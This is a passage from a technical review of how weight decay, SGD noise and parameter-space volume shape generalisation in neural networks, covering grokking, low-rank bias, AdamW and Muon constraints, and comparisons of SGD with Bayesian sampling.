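The penalty has to suit the problem. For a 10 × 10 matrix of rank two with 70 known entries, a nuclear-norm penalty eliminated the unwanted singular values one at a time, smallest first, until the model had recovered the matrix. On problems of this kind, an L1 penalty on the entries produced no grokking unless the matrix was extremely sparse.

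Notsawo and colleagues found that depth could replace the L1 penalty. They wrote each coefficient as a product of several factors, as in a diagonal linear network, and started training from small values. Gradient descent then recovered the sparse coefficients without a penalty. Deeper models needed fewer measurements but took longer to train. Here, implicit regularisation takes the place of an explicit penalty, as Varma and colleagues conjecture, but it favours coefficients that are sparse rather than small in L2 norm. A small L2 penalty on the factors, which favours sparse products, also led to grokking when there were more than two factors and the starting values were large.

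The results also held for non-linear networks. Notsawo and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 40% of the sums modulo 97 with an L1, L2 or nuclear-norm penalty. In each case, the network memorised the sums before it generalised, and a smaller penalty or learning rate made the delay longer. They saw similar behaviour on MNIST. When they trained one ReLU network to imitate another, a penalty on errors in the function's derivatives had the same effect on the delay.

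These experiments make late generalisation weaker evidence of a bias towards small L2 norm. An implicit bias towards sparsity or low rank could produce the same test-accuracy curve, and gradient descent has such biases in some architectures.

### Does the weight norm predict generalisation?

If weight decay drives grokking, a falling norm can be a good sign that a network is about to generalise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared five configurations of networks with 512 hidden units, which differed in architecture, activation function and optimiser. The networks generalised at a similar norm, with a root-mean-square weight of 0.0219 and a standard deviation of 0.0032. Switching from ReLU to GELU, a smoother activation function, made the network reach this value 6.9 times as fast but hardly changed the value itself. The strength of weight decay had the largest effect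 on grokking, and only a narrow range of strengths worked well.

This relationship doesn't hold when something else causes generalisation. In the networks that Notsawo and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose during training and kept rising after generalisation. In Gromov's unregularised run, the norms of the weight matrices began to grow just as the network started to generalise. A threshold that the norm falls below under weight decay can't be used to predict generalisation in a network whose norm is increasing.

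Michaud also regards the norm as an imperfect guide to generalisation, even though he co-wrote *Omnigrok*. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can increase their norm without changing the function, so a network that generalises perfectly can have almost any large norm. He suggests that the norm affects how common generalising solutions are in the region the optimiser searches. At large norms, he and his colleagues often saw a gap between training and test performance only when they shrank the training set, which he couldn't yet explain.

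DeMoss and colleagues give another reason why a small norm doesn't imply a simple network. The information a weight can hold depends on its range divided by its precision. If a weight has a range of 1 and its value matters to the nearest 0.001, it can hold about 10 bits, and halving its range removes only one bit. Weight decay limits the range, but a network can still store detail in small differences between weights, and they found that this happens in practice. To limit the useful precision as well, their method adds random noise to the weights during training. It also penalises the effective dimension of the weight matrices.

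### Comparing the circuits

Two networks can score 100% on modular addition using different methods. Even networks trained in the same way may use different frequencies, so a fair comparison has to be based on the kind of algorithm they use. Very few studies have compared the algorithms that networks learn with and without weight decay, and most of those studies also changed something else.

The clearest theoretical prediction comes from *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2024) by Morwani and others. They considered a network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation, and proved that margin maximisation alone leads to trigonometric features. For a pair of numbers a and b and a candidate answer c, each hidden unit in a maximum-margin network has the weights

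cos(2πka/p + φ₁), cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) and cos(2πkc/p + φ₃)

up to a common scale, where p is the modulus, k is the unit's frequency and the angles φ satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The unit adds the first two cosines and squares the sum, which produces a term that depends on a + b. Multiplying by the third cosine compares this with c. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the useful terms from all the units add up when c is the right answer.

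The theorem supports the idea that explicit and implicit regularisation could lead to the same algorithm, since both are linked to large margins, but it doesn't describe either exactly. Its norm adds up the cubes of the hidden units' norms, because each unit's output is cubic in its weights, whereas an L2 penalty adds up their squares. The theorem also describes the global maximum of the margin over all possible sums, which training on only some of them need not reach. A maximum-margin network of this kind uses every available frequency, which means 56 for p = 113, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five.

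Gromov had already written down weights of the same form as an exact solution in the limit of a very wide network, and he compared them with the weights that training found. For each hidden unit, he calculated φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃, which is zero in his solution. In networks trained by gradient descent without regularisation, the values clustered strongly around zero, and with AdamW they clustered even more tightly. Both methods therefore found roughly the same features. Because AdamW differs from gradient descent in its step sizes as well as its weight decay, the comparison can't show which of these caused the tighter clustering. At the same width, trained networks could also be more accurate than the theoretical solution with random angles, because training adjusted the angles so that unwanted terms cancelled better.

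*Why Do You Grok?* questions this result. It uses the same type of network, but notes that in practice gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution. Its own theory adds a tiny penalty on the largest weight to imitate Adam's implicit bias. If that penalty describes Adam well, Adam's implicit bias differs from the effect of an L2 penalty even when both lead to generalisation.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics*, which also studies two-layer networks, goes further and describes weight decay as a threshold for trigonometric structure to form. This is hard to reconcile with Gromov's unregularised networks unless the threshold depends on the loss function or other details of training. Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of their transformers and saw a milder difference, with the circular arrangement of the numbers easier to see in networks trained with weight decay. They did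 not work out how either kind of network computed its answers.

A change of architecture can even reverse the effect of weight decay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) compared a standard network, in which the dominant frequencies explained up to 54% of the variance in the middle layer's activations, with a network that rescales its activations to a fixed length. With a weight decay of 1, the trigonometric circuit in the rescaled network was much less coherent, apparently because weight decay and rescaling worked against each other. Without weight decay, the same network had strong trigonometric structure. The rescaled network provides one of the few comparisons in which only weight decay changes.

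*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found sparse trigonometric features in all three models it inspected after they had generalised. This makes it more plausible that the task itself strongly favours such features, whatever the architecture. Notsawo and colleagues, however, remark that networks trained with L1, L2 and nuclear-norm penalties have very different properties. All three penalties can lead to generalisation on modular addition, but the researchers' main experiments track accuracy and norms, so they don't establish whether the networks add in the same way.

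## What happens when SGD and weight decay act together?

Weight decay interacts with SGD's own regularisation and often strengthens it. It holds down the weight norm, which changes how far each step turns the weights and how long the noise lasts. The combination can also produce low-rank weight matrices. Developers of language models mostly use AdamW or, more recently, Muon instead of SGD, and with these optimisers weight decay limits a different norm.

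### Networks that ignore the size of their weights

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a layer doubles its input but leaves its output unchanged. If this holds for all the weights, the network is scale-invariant, meaning that L(cθ) = L(θ) for any c > 0.

An L2 penalty can't restrict which functions a scale-invariant network computes, because the network can compute the same functions at any nonzero weight norm. The penalised loss has no minimum, since shrinking the weights lowers the penalty without changing L.

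The norm still affects training. If the weights are twice as long, the gradient is half as long, and a step of a given length turns the weights through only half the angle. The speed at which SGD changes the direction of θ, and therefore the function, depends on the effective learning rate

η/‖θ‖²

Scale invariance also makes the gradient perpendicular to θ, so by Pythagoras every gradient step lengthens the weights. If batch gradients have a typical length of σ/‖θ‖, each step adds η²σ²/‖θ‖² to the squared norm, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖θ‖². These balance when

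‖θ‖⁴ = ησ²/(2λ)

At this norm, the effective learning rate is √(2ηλ)/σ. Making λ 16 times as large halves the norm and quadruples the effective learning rate. Doubling λ while halving η leaves the effective learning rate unchanged, because it depends only on their product. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing and the effective learning rate eventually falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps.

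Li, Wang and Yu (2022) proved in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* that, for small steps, the weights' direction follows the same random motion along the zero-loss set with or without weight decay, but exponentially more slowly without it. By their formula, k steps with weight decay correspond to (exp(4ηλk) − 1)/(4ηλ) steps without it. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 50,000 steps with weight decay would correspond to about 110 million without.

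They also proved that after about 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithmic factors, the distribution of the network's predictions no longer depends on where training started. In the limit of small steps, λ therefore affects how soon SGD reaches this distribution but not what the distribution is. The proof assumes that the zero-loss set is connected and that noise persists in every direction along it. The noise assumption rules out fits so exact that every example's gradient vanishes.

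Li and colleagues trained a scale-invariant ResNet on CIFAR-10 with learning rate η = 0.8 and weight decay λ = 0.0005. Accuracy and weight norm levelled off within 100 epochs, but final test accuracy was higher the longer they trained at this learning rate before lowering it. The network was therefore still changing in a useful way after both measures had levelled off.

### Keeping the noise alive in image networks

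Ordinary networks are not exactly scale-invariant, so the effective learning rate can't be the whole explanation. D'Angelo and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't need scale invariance. In classification without a penalty, the weights keep growing after the network has fitted its data, and SGD's noise fades as the gradients shrink. Weight decay prevents this growth and, combined with a large learning rate, keeps the training loss above zero, so the noise persists even though the labels are correct.

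They conjecture that the average of the network's outputs over such a run matches a stationary point of

L + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ησ²‖J‖²

Here J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and σ measures how strongly the loss still responds to those outputs. When the network fits the data exactly under squared loss, ‖J‖² is the Hessian trace that label noise penalises. Unlike with label noise, σ depends on η and λ, so increasing λ strengthens the noise penalty as well as the penalty on large weights.

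To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with many combinations of η and λ. Combinations with the same product ηλ had similar test errors and values of ‖J‖. The best product was about 0.005 (for example, η = 0.5 and λ = 0.01). Larger products reduced ‖J‖ further but increased the test error.

A second experiment trained scale-invariant networks with their weights kept on a sphere of fixed radius. Test error still depended on the learning rate and was lowest at an intermediate value. Since the norm was constant, a smaller norm can't explain the improvement.

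The benefit of the noise appears only after the noise is reduced, either by averaging the weights over recent steps or by lowering the learning rate. Averaging worked slightly better. However, the relation between learning rate and ‖J‖ reversed when the team lowered the learning rate instead of averaging, so the two methods give conflicting evidence about the mechanism. The team suspects that lowering the learning rate changes the noise and hence the penalty, but the formula remains a conjecture with mixed support.

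### When the two effects do add up

The effects can add up if something other than weight decay keeps the noise going. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a linear network to reproduce its input x from noisy targets. The network was

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

The network returns x when both weight matrices are zero, so zero weights are the exact solution with the smallest norm. The network also returns x if the first layer scales each coordinate by any factor a and the second layer scales it by 1/a.

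Suppose that there are d coordinates and that the target noise in one of them has variance v. On the set of exact solutions, the noise penalty and the L2 penalty for that coordinate add up to

(ηd/B)(a² + v/a²) + (λ/2)((a − 1)² + (1/a − 1)²)

The first term is smallest at a = v^(1/4) and the second at a = 1. For v = 4, η = 0.005 and B = d = 16, the sum is smallest at a = 1.41 without weight decay, 1.31 for λ = 0.01 and 1.11 for λ = 0.1. In the experiments, SGD settled very close to the values this formula predicts. No finite λ brings the weights to zero unless v is 1.

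If all coordinates are equally noisy, the noise penalty is the same for every rotation of the hidden layer, so weight decay determines the choice and selects zero weights. The result also depends on the parametrisation. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, noise alone drove the product to zero. The network could still compute the same functions, but noise and weight decay now favoured the same solution rather than different ones.

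### Low-rank weight matrices

A fully connected layer's gradient on a single example has rank one, so the gradient update from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Without weight decay, these updates accumulate throughout training. Weight decay multiplies each past update by 1 − ηλ at every step, so the weights come to consist mostly of recent updates.

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turned this into a bound. Once the weight norm has stabilised, each fully connected layer is within a relative error ε of a matrix of rank at most

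B log(2/ε)/(ηλ)

The bound holds for any data and any layer width, but it is usually very loose. With batch size B = 6, η = 0.1, λ = 0.016 and relative error ε = 0.3, it is about 7,100 for a layer 10,000 units wide. With the more typical values B = 128 and λ = 0.0005, and ε = 0.1, it is over seven million, which places no restriction on a layer of that width.

The bound does predict the right trends. In ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, smaller batches, larger learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank of the weight matrices. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected the rank. Galanti and colleagues conclude that weight decay is necessary for this low-rank bias. It can't be necessary in every network, since Razin and Cohen found low-rank solutions in matrix factorisation with small starting weights and no penalty. In one comparison, networks trained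 with smaller batches had both lower rank and better test accuracy, but batch size affects much besides rank. Galanti and colleagues describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal.

#### Jumps from higher to lower rank

SGD noise can also move a network between local minima of the L2-penalised loss. In a linear network with three or more layers, there can be many such minima of different rank, and gradient descent may stop at one whose rank is too high. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that SGD can jump from such a minimum to one of lower rank but, for small enough η and λ, cannot jump back.

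These jumps are possible because the penalised minima are not exact fits, so SGD's noise never vanishes. In matrix completion, SGD might by chance draw known entries from only a few columns for a long time. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero. Those weights can't grow back, because in a deep linear network the gradient along a very small singular value is even smaller, so weight decay outweighs it.

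Such a run of luck is rare. Missing one column of a 2 × 2 matrix for 50 steps in a row, for example, has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵. Jumps can happen sooner in other ways. In one experiment with a three-layer network, a large learning rate and a strong penalty, the matrix dropped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot also continued training with gentler settings from various points in this run. The network filled in the missing entry incorrectly when they started before the jump and correctly when they started after it. On a harder version of the task, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did.

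The theorem implies that, given unlimited time, SGD reaches rank one or less even if the data require a higher rank, so training would have to stop at the right moment. The proof also assumes that SGD draws each example independently. In practice, every example appears once per epoch, which may prevent the long runs of lucky draws.

#### Rank in practical networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, measured singular values during training in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Effective rank, which is low when a few singular values are much larger than the rest, generally fell during training, and stronger weight decay made it fall further. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from nearly every weight matrix hardly changed performance. This suggests that an L2 penalty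 lowers rank in practice because it pushes all the singular values towards zero but the loss depends mainly on the large ones, so the small ones decay. With too much weight decay, all the singular values collapsed.

Yunis also found that effective rank dropped just as networks grokked modular addition and MNIST, but this timing doesn't show that low rank causes generalisation. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that in two language-like tasks, low rank appeared only after the network had generalised, as a result of continued weight decay. In one task, the two largest singular values of an attention matrix started at about 1.39 and 1.36. They were still close together when the network generalised, but by step 20,000 in one run they were 1.24 and less than 0.001. Without weight decay, they stayed close throughout.

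### Language models trained for one pass

A language model often sees each piece of text only once, so it has little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters this way and found almost no gap between training and test loss, even without weight decay. Yet with AdamW, weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no weight decay. A plain L2 penalty had a similar effect, as did weight decay with SGD and momentum.

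They traced the improvement to the effective learning rate, which for AdamW is η/‖θ‖ rather than η/‖θ‖², because Adam's steps hardly depend on the gradient's length. To isolate this effect, they trained models without weight decay and adjusted η during training so that η/‖θ‖ matched the runs with weight decay. The loss curves matched throughout, so in this setting a suitable learning-rate schedule can replace weight decay.

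The higher effective learning rate produces larger steps, which move the model away from its starting point faster but also add more noise, so the loss is higher for much of the run. As the learning rate falls towards the end, the noise fades and the loss drops below that of the run without weight decay. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with nearly equal losses for 60,000 steps and a lower final loss with weight decay.

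The replacement worked only with 32-bit numbers. Developers usually train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores each number with far fewer digits. In that format, the models with the adjusted schedule diverged midway through training. At a learning rate of 0.001 and with longer passages of text, all three runs without weight decay also diverged, but runs with it stayed stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented divergence but slowed training.

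Weight decay affects how well these models learn from fine-tuning as well as their training loss, and the value that gives the lowest validation loss is not always the best for fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with up to four billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens of text per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a lower validation loss than 0.3 or 1.0, but the model trained with 0.3 performed best after fine-tuning. With 20 tokens per parameter, the best value for validation loss was between 0.5 and 1.0, and the best value after fine-tuning was 1.0 for every model.

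### Does weight decay make training more stable?

Stability can mean avoiding divergence or having low curvature. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied the second in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*. An L2 penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so one would expect the largest eigenvalue of the unpenalised loss to settle at 2/η − λ instead of 2/η. For η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the expected value is 99.98 instead of 100. But in a fully connected ReLU network trained with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the eigenvalue settled at about 80.

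Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero, which may also reduce curvature. Above a critical λ, this reduction cancels the loss gradient's tendency to increase curvature, so curvature stops rising early. This did not happen in the convolutional networks tested, because the pull towards zero was too poorly aligned with the direction that reduces curvature. Curvature still rose more slowly with weight decay, and its oscillations near 2/η died down sooner.

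Even at the lower curvature, the loss of the fully connected network still rose and fell from step to step, as it does at the edge of stability. Saether and colleagues therefore warn against treating a largest eigenvalue well below 2/η as proof that training is stable. It also follows that weight decay can lead to flatter solutions without batch noise, at least in some architectures.

### What AdamW and Muon limit

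*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) explains that, with optimisers other than SGD, the shape of the step determines which norm is limited by weight decay. AdamW typically moves a weight by at most about η per step, however large the gradient, while weight decay pulls it back by ηλ|θᵢ|. The two amounts are equal at |θᵢ| = 1/λ, so no weight can stay much above that size. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), Xie and Li proved that if AdamW converges, it reaches a stationary point of the problem of minimising the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

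Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, using the accumulated gradient with all its singular values set to one, so the step is equally large in every direction the gradient contains. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with weight decay λ approaches a stationary point of the loss subject to the constraint that no weight matrix has a singular value above 1/λ. If a matrix starts outside this limit, the excess is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate.

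Muon with weight decay and an L2 penalty can favour different solutions. For example, two weight matrices might fit the data equally well, one with singular values 5, 5 and 5 and the other with 8, 0 and 0. Their squared Frobenius norms are 75 and 64, so an L2 penalty favours the second, which has rank one. Muon with λ = 0.15 limits each singular value to 6.7, which allows only the first.

With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 and both matrices are allowed. Unlike an L2 penalty, such a limit doesn't rank the solutions inside it. AdamW's limit at λ = 0.1 is also 10, far above the size of most individual weights in a trained network. So at ordinary settings these theorems do little to predict which solution a run will reach, and weight decay's effect on the effective learning rate probably matters more.

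The optimisers differ in a similar way without weight decay. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that, with a suitably decreasing learning rate, gradient descent with momentum tends towards stationary points of the L2 margin problem, while Muon tends towards those of a margin problem whose norm is based on the largest singular value of each matrix. Each optimiser's implicit bias and weight decay therefore involve closely related norms, but for Muon neither is the L2 norm.

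### Language models that repeat limited data

When text is scarce, developers train on it several times, and overfitting returns. The best weight decay then rises well above the usual 0.1. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best value was 1.6 for a 300-million-parameter model trained for 16 passes over the data, and 3.2 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for eight. If weight decay is too weak, larger models can appear worse than smaller ones. With strong weight decay, the loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that the best value rises with the number of repetitions, reaching 1.6 even for a 30-million-parameter model.

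Strong weight decay helps only in some regimes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the estimated penalty for overfitting by about 70%, but increased the loss at every compute budget when the models saw the data only once. With 250 million distinct tokens, the stronger setting was better only above a certain amount of training.

These results limit the conclusion of D'Angelo and colleagues that weight decay is seldom valuable as an explicit regulariser. Weight decay clearly reduces overfitting when language models train on repeated data. It is harder to say whether it does so through smaller weights or a higher effective learning rate, because researchers usually tune weight decay and learning rate together in this setting. Matching the effective learning rate without weight decay, as in the GPT-2 experiment, would help separate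 these two explanations.

How much weight decay a model needs also depends on what else regularises it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared an ordinary language model, which predicts the next token, with a diffusion model, which learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Both had a billion parameters and were trained for 96 passes over a billion tokens. Removing weight decay severely harmed the ordinary model but hardly affected the diffusion model.

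Diffusion language models train on text with random parts hidden, so the same text looks different on each pass and is harder to memorise. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), with 100 million distinct tokens and weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a validation loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, both improved and their losses became comparable. Much of the apparent advantage of diffusion models on scarce data came from comparing them with ordinary models that had too little weight decay.

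## Does the preference come from SGD or from the space of parameters?

Both SGD and the parameter space contribute, and the balance depends on the amount of data. Randomly drawn weights that fit the training data can predict new data much better than chance, so part of the preference comes from the way parameters map to functions. But gradient training finds better networks than random draws do, especially when there are few examples. The random batches of SGD seem to matter less, since full-batch gradient descent can match SGD on a standard image task.

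### Choosing by volume

Guess and check trains a network without gradients by redrawing all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. Its only preference among exact fits is for functions that many parameter settings compute. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes the volume hypothesis as the claim that networks would still generalise well if guess and check replaced gradient descent.

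Drawing parameters uniformly can make some functions more likely than others. In the model f(x) = uvx, with u and v drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the slope uv is within 0.1 of zero in 33% of draws, but above 0.9 or below −0.9 in only 0.5%. In the model f(x) = wx, with w drawn the same way, each of these ranges has a 10% chance. Writing the slope as a product therefore favours small slopes, as does an L2 penalty on u and v.

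Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain how such a preference can produce generalisation. If a random draw computes the right function with probability p, guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so it effectively chooses from a list of 1/p functions. For a list of that length, classical theory bounds the test error at roughly ln(1/p)/n after n examples. With p = 10⁻³⁰ and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.7%. The number of weights affects the bound only through p.

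*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) bounds the test error of ReLU networks whose weights are drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the data. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d explains the data. A larger network of width W and depth D can imitate it if the spare units have almost no influence on the units that imitate the small network. This constrains about wW of the W² weights in each layer and leaves the rest free. The test error is then at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, although the larger network has about 10 million weights.

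The bound still grows with the width W, so it doesn't explain why wider networks often do better. It also weakens quickly when labels are wrong. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the error bound is of order Wε, so for W = 1,000 it is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

### The L2 penalty as a Gaussian prior

In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameters, and reweights it by how well each setting explains the data. The result is the posterior. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, the posterior density has the form

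exp(−(L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²)/T)

where the temperature T sets how sharply the distribution concentrates on low values. The density is highest where the L2-penalised loss is lowest, so minimising that loss finds the single most probable setting. A sampler instead draws settings in proportion to the density, so the number of good settings nearby also counts.

The most probable setting can be very different from a typical draw. For a Gaussian prior over a million weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the most probable setting has all weights at zero, but nearly every draw has a norm close to 200.

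The minimum with more volume around it can also have the larger norm. For example, a loss with one weight could have two equally deep minima, one at θ = 1 with curvature 100 and one at θ = 3 with curvature 1. At a low temperature T, the density around each minimum is a bell curve with a width proportional to √(T/h), where h is the curvature. Without a penalty, a sampler is therefore 10 times as likely to be near θ = 3 as near θ = 1.

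A small penalty (λ/2)θ² adds λ/2 to the loss at the first minimum and 9λ/2 at the second, so it multiplies these odds by exp(−4λ/T). The odds are even when λ/T is about 0.58, and about 5.5 to 1 in favour of θ = 1 when λ/T = 1. Minimising the penalised loss gives a point near θ = 1 for any positive λ, however small. The sampler reliably ends up near that point only if the temperature is low relative to λ.

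With a loss averaged over n examples, the standard Bayesian posterior has T = 1/n. For 50,000 examples and λ = 0.0005, λ/T is 25, so the penalty would favour θ = 1 by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, and the difference in width would hardly matter. But a minimum's volume depends on the product of its widths in all directions. If the second minimum were ten times as wide in each of 44 directions, with the same difference in squared norm, its larger volume would outweigh the penalty. In a network with millions of weights, either the penalty or the volume could dominate.

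### Why SGD is not an exact sampler

A Langevin sampler draws from this posterior by taking gradient steps and adding Gaussian noise of fixed strength. *MCMC* (2025) contrasts it with SGD, which is used to find a single low-loss parameter setting and has no explicit noise term. SGD's random batches do add noise, though. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that if this noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, SGD with small steps would behave like a Langevin sampler whose temperature depended on the noise's strength.

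Real batch noise, by contrast, is usually stronger in directions of high curvature, and it can fade as the network fits its data. If the gradient noise has variance c, SGD fluctuates around a minimum of curvature h with variance proportional to c/h. Under label noise, c is proportional to h, so the effective temperature of the sharp minimum in the example would be 100 times that of the wide one. SGD would escape the sharp minimum much more easily, and the odds in favour of θ = 3 could be far higher than 10 to 1.

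If the labels are correct and both minima fit every example exactly, the noise vanishes at both. SGD can then settle in whichever minimum it reaches first. From a start near zero, this would usually be θ = 1, so SGD could prefer the small-norm solution even without a penalty and despite its smaller volume.

Even when the noise persists, it doesn't generally give the right distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate has its own stationary distribution around an optimum, which approximates the posterior only with suitable settings. The time needed to cross barriers in the loss is another obstacle. For a barrier of height ΔL at temperature T, the typical crossing time grows like exp(ΔL/T), a factor of about 500 million when ΔL is 20 times T.

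For these reasons, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think training is unlikely to sample from the exact posterior. They find a weaker hypothesis more plausible, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to that region's total prior volume. The random start would then select regions roughly in proportion to their volume, even if SGD distorts the distribution inside each one.

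### Measuring volume without the norm

Singular learning theory studies Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function. It measures volume with the local learning coefficient. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ∝ ε^γ

up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the coefficient. (Most authors write it as λ.) A smaller γ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance ε tightens. For the loss θ², γ is ½, and for θ⁴ it is ¼. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the acceptable range of θ is 0.0002 wide for θ² and 0.02 wide for θ⁴. The Hessian at the minimum of θ⁴ is zero, so it can't describe this difference in scaling. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, accordingly argues that generalisation is not just a question of broad basins.

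Rescaling the weights without changing the function doesn't change the coefficient γ. In the model uvx, the weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have γ = ½, although their norms are about 1.4 and 10. Multiplying all the weights of a scale-invariant network by a constant greater than 1 increases the volume V(ε) but leaves its exponent γ unchanged.

The coefficient γ can be the same for solutions that generalise differently. Where Cooper's theorem applies, the training loss under squared error is curved in as many directions as there are target values to fit. With 50,000 target values, γ is half that, 25,000, at every exact fit, whether or not the fit generalises. The coefficient is more informative for the expected loss over all possible data, because solutions can differ in how many directions that loss is curved.

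Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume itself instead of its exponent, measuring it as the probability that a randomly initialised network behaves like a given trained one. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimated a probability of one in 10^(360 million). Their method usually underestimates the volume, and they don't know how close it comes to the true value.

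They also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse than the normal network and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

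The volume also fell throughout the training of Pythia, as one would expect if the network was learning more complex behaviour. This isn't a measurement independent of the norm, because a Gaussian initialisation gives less weight to settings far from zero. In nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, the cost of describing a region of parameter space is, up to a constant,

E‖θ‖²/(2s²) − log V

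where s is the standard deviation of the initial weights, V is the region's ordinary volume and E denotes the average over the region. An L2 penalty charges only for the first term. A region can therefore be cheap to describe because its weights are small or because it is large.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that the norm kept growing in networks that grokked modular addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay, as it did in Gromov's unregularised run. The experiment doesn't show what happened to the volume. Scherlis and Belrose did not track the norm separately or estimate the local learning coefficient. When they varied how closely a network had to match Pythia, the volume scaled roughly as it would for a loss curved in every direction. Published estimates of the coefficient are lower than this scaling implies, and Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their Gaussian prior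 or their measure of behaviour explains the difference.

### SGD against random sampling

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed comparison of the two distributions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST digits to tell even digits from odd ones. They repeated this a million times from different random starts and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test digits. They counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels agreed.

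Drawing random parameters until a network fits 10,000 digits is infeasible, so the researchers approximated random sampling with a Gaussian process, which is equivalent to a Bayesian neural network of infinite width, and drew a million functions from it. They identified each function by how it labelled 100 digits. Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings, 913 appeared in both the SGD and random samples. These accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws, and their frequencies under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

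Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They suggest that some functions occupy so much more volume than others that the regions from which SGD reaches them are also larger. A kernel-regime approximation of gradient descent produced functions that accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. In this experiment, SGD therefore matched random sampling more closely than it matched the standard theory of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks.

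The agreement weakened when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods then made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks, and test error was 13.4% for the trained networks against 5.80% for the random draws. The volume differences between functions are smaller with partly random labels, so other properties of the optimiser have more influence.

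The remaining effects of the optimiser, which Mingard and colleagues treat as second-order, are not always small. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14%. Most of their runs also stopped at the first epoch without training errors. The slow drifts caused by weight decay and label noise occur mainly after that point, so the experiment had little chance of detecting them.

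### Guess and check with real networks

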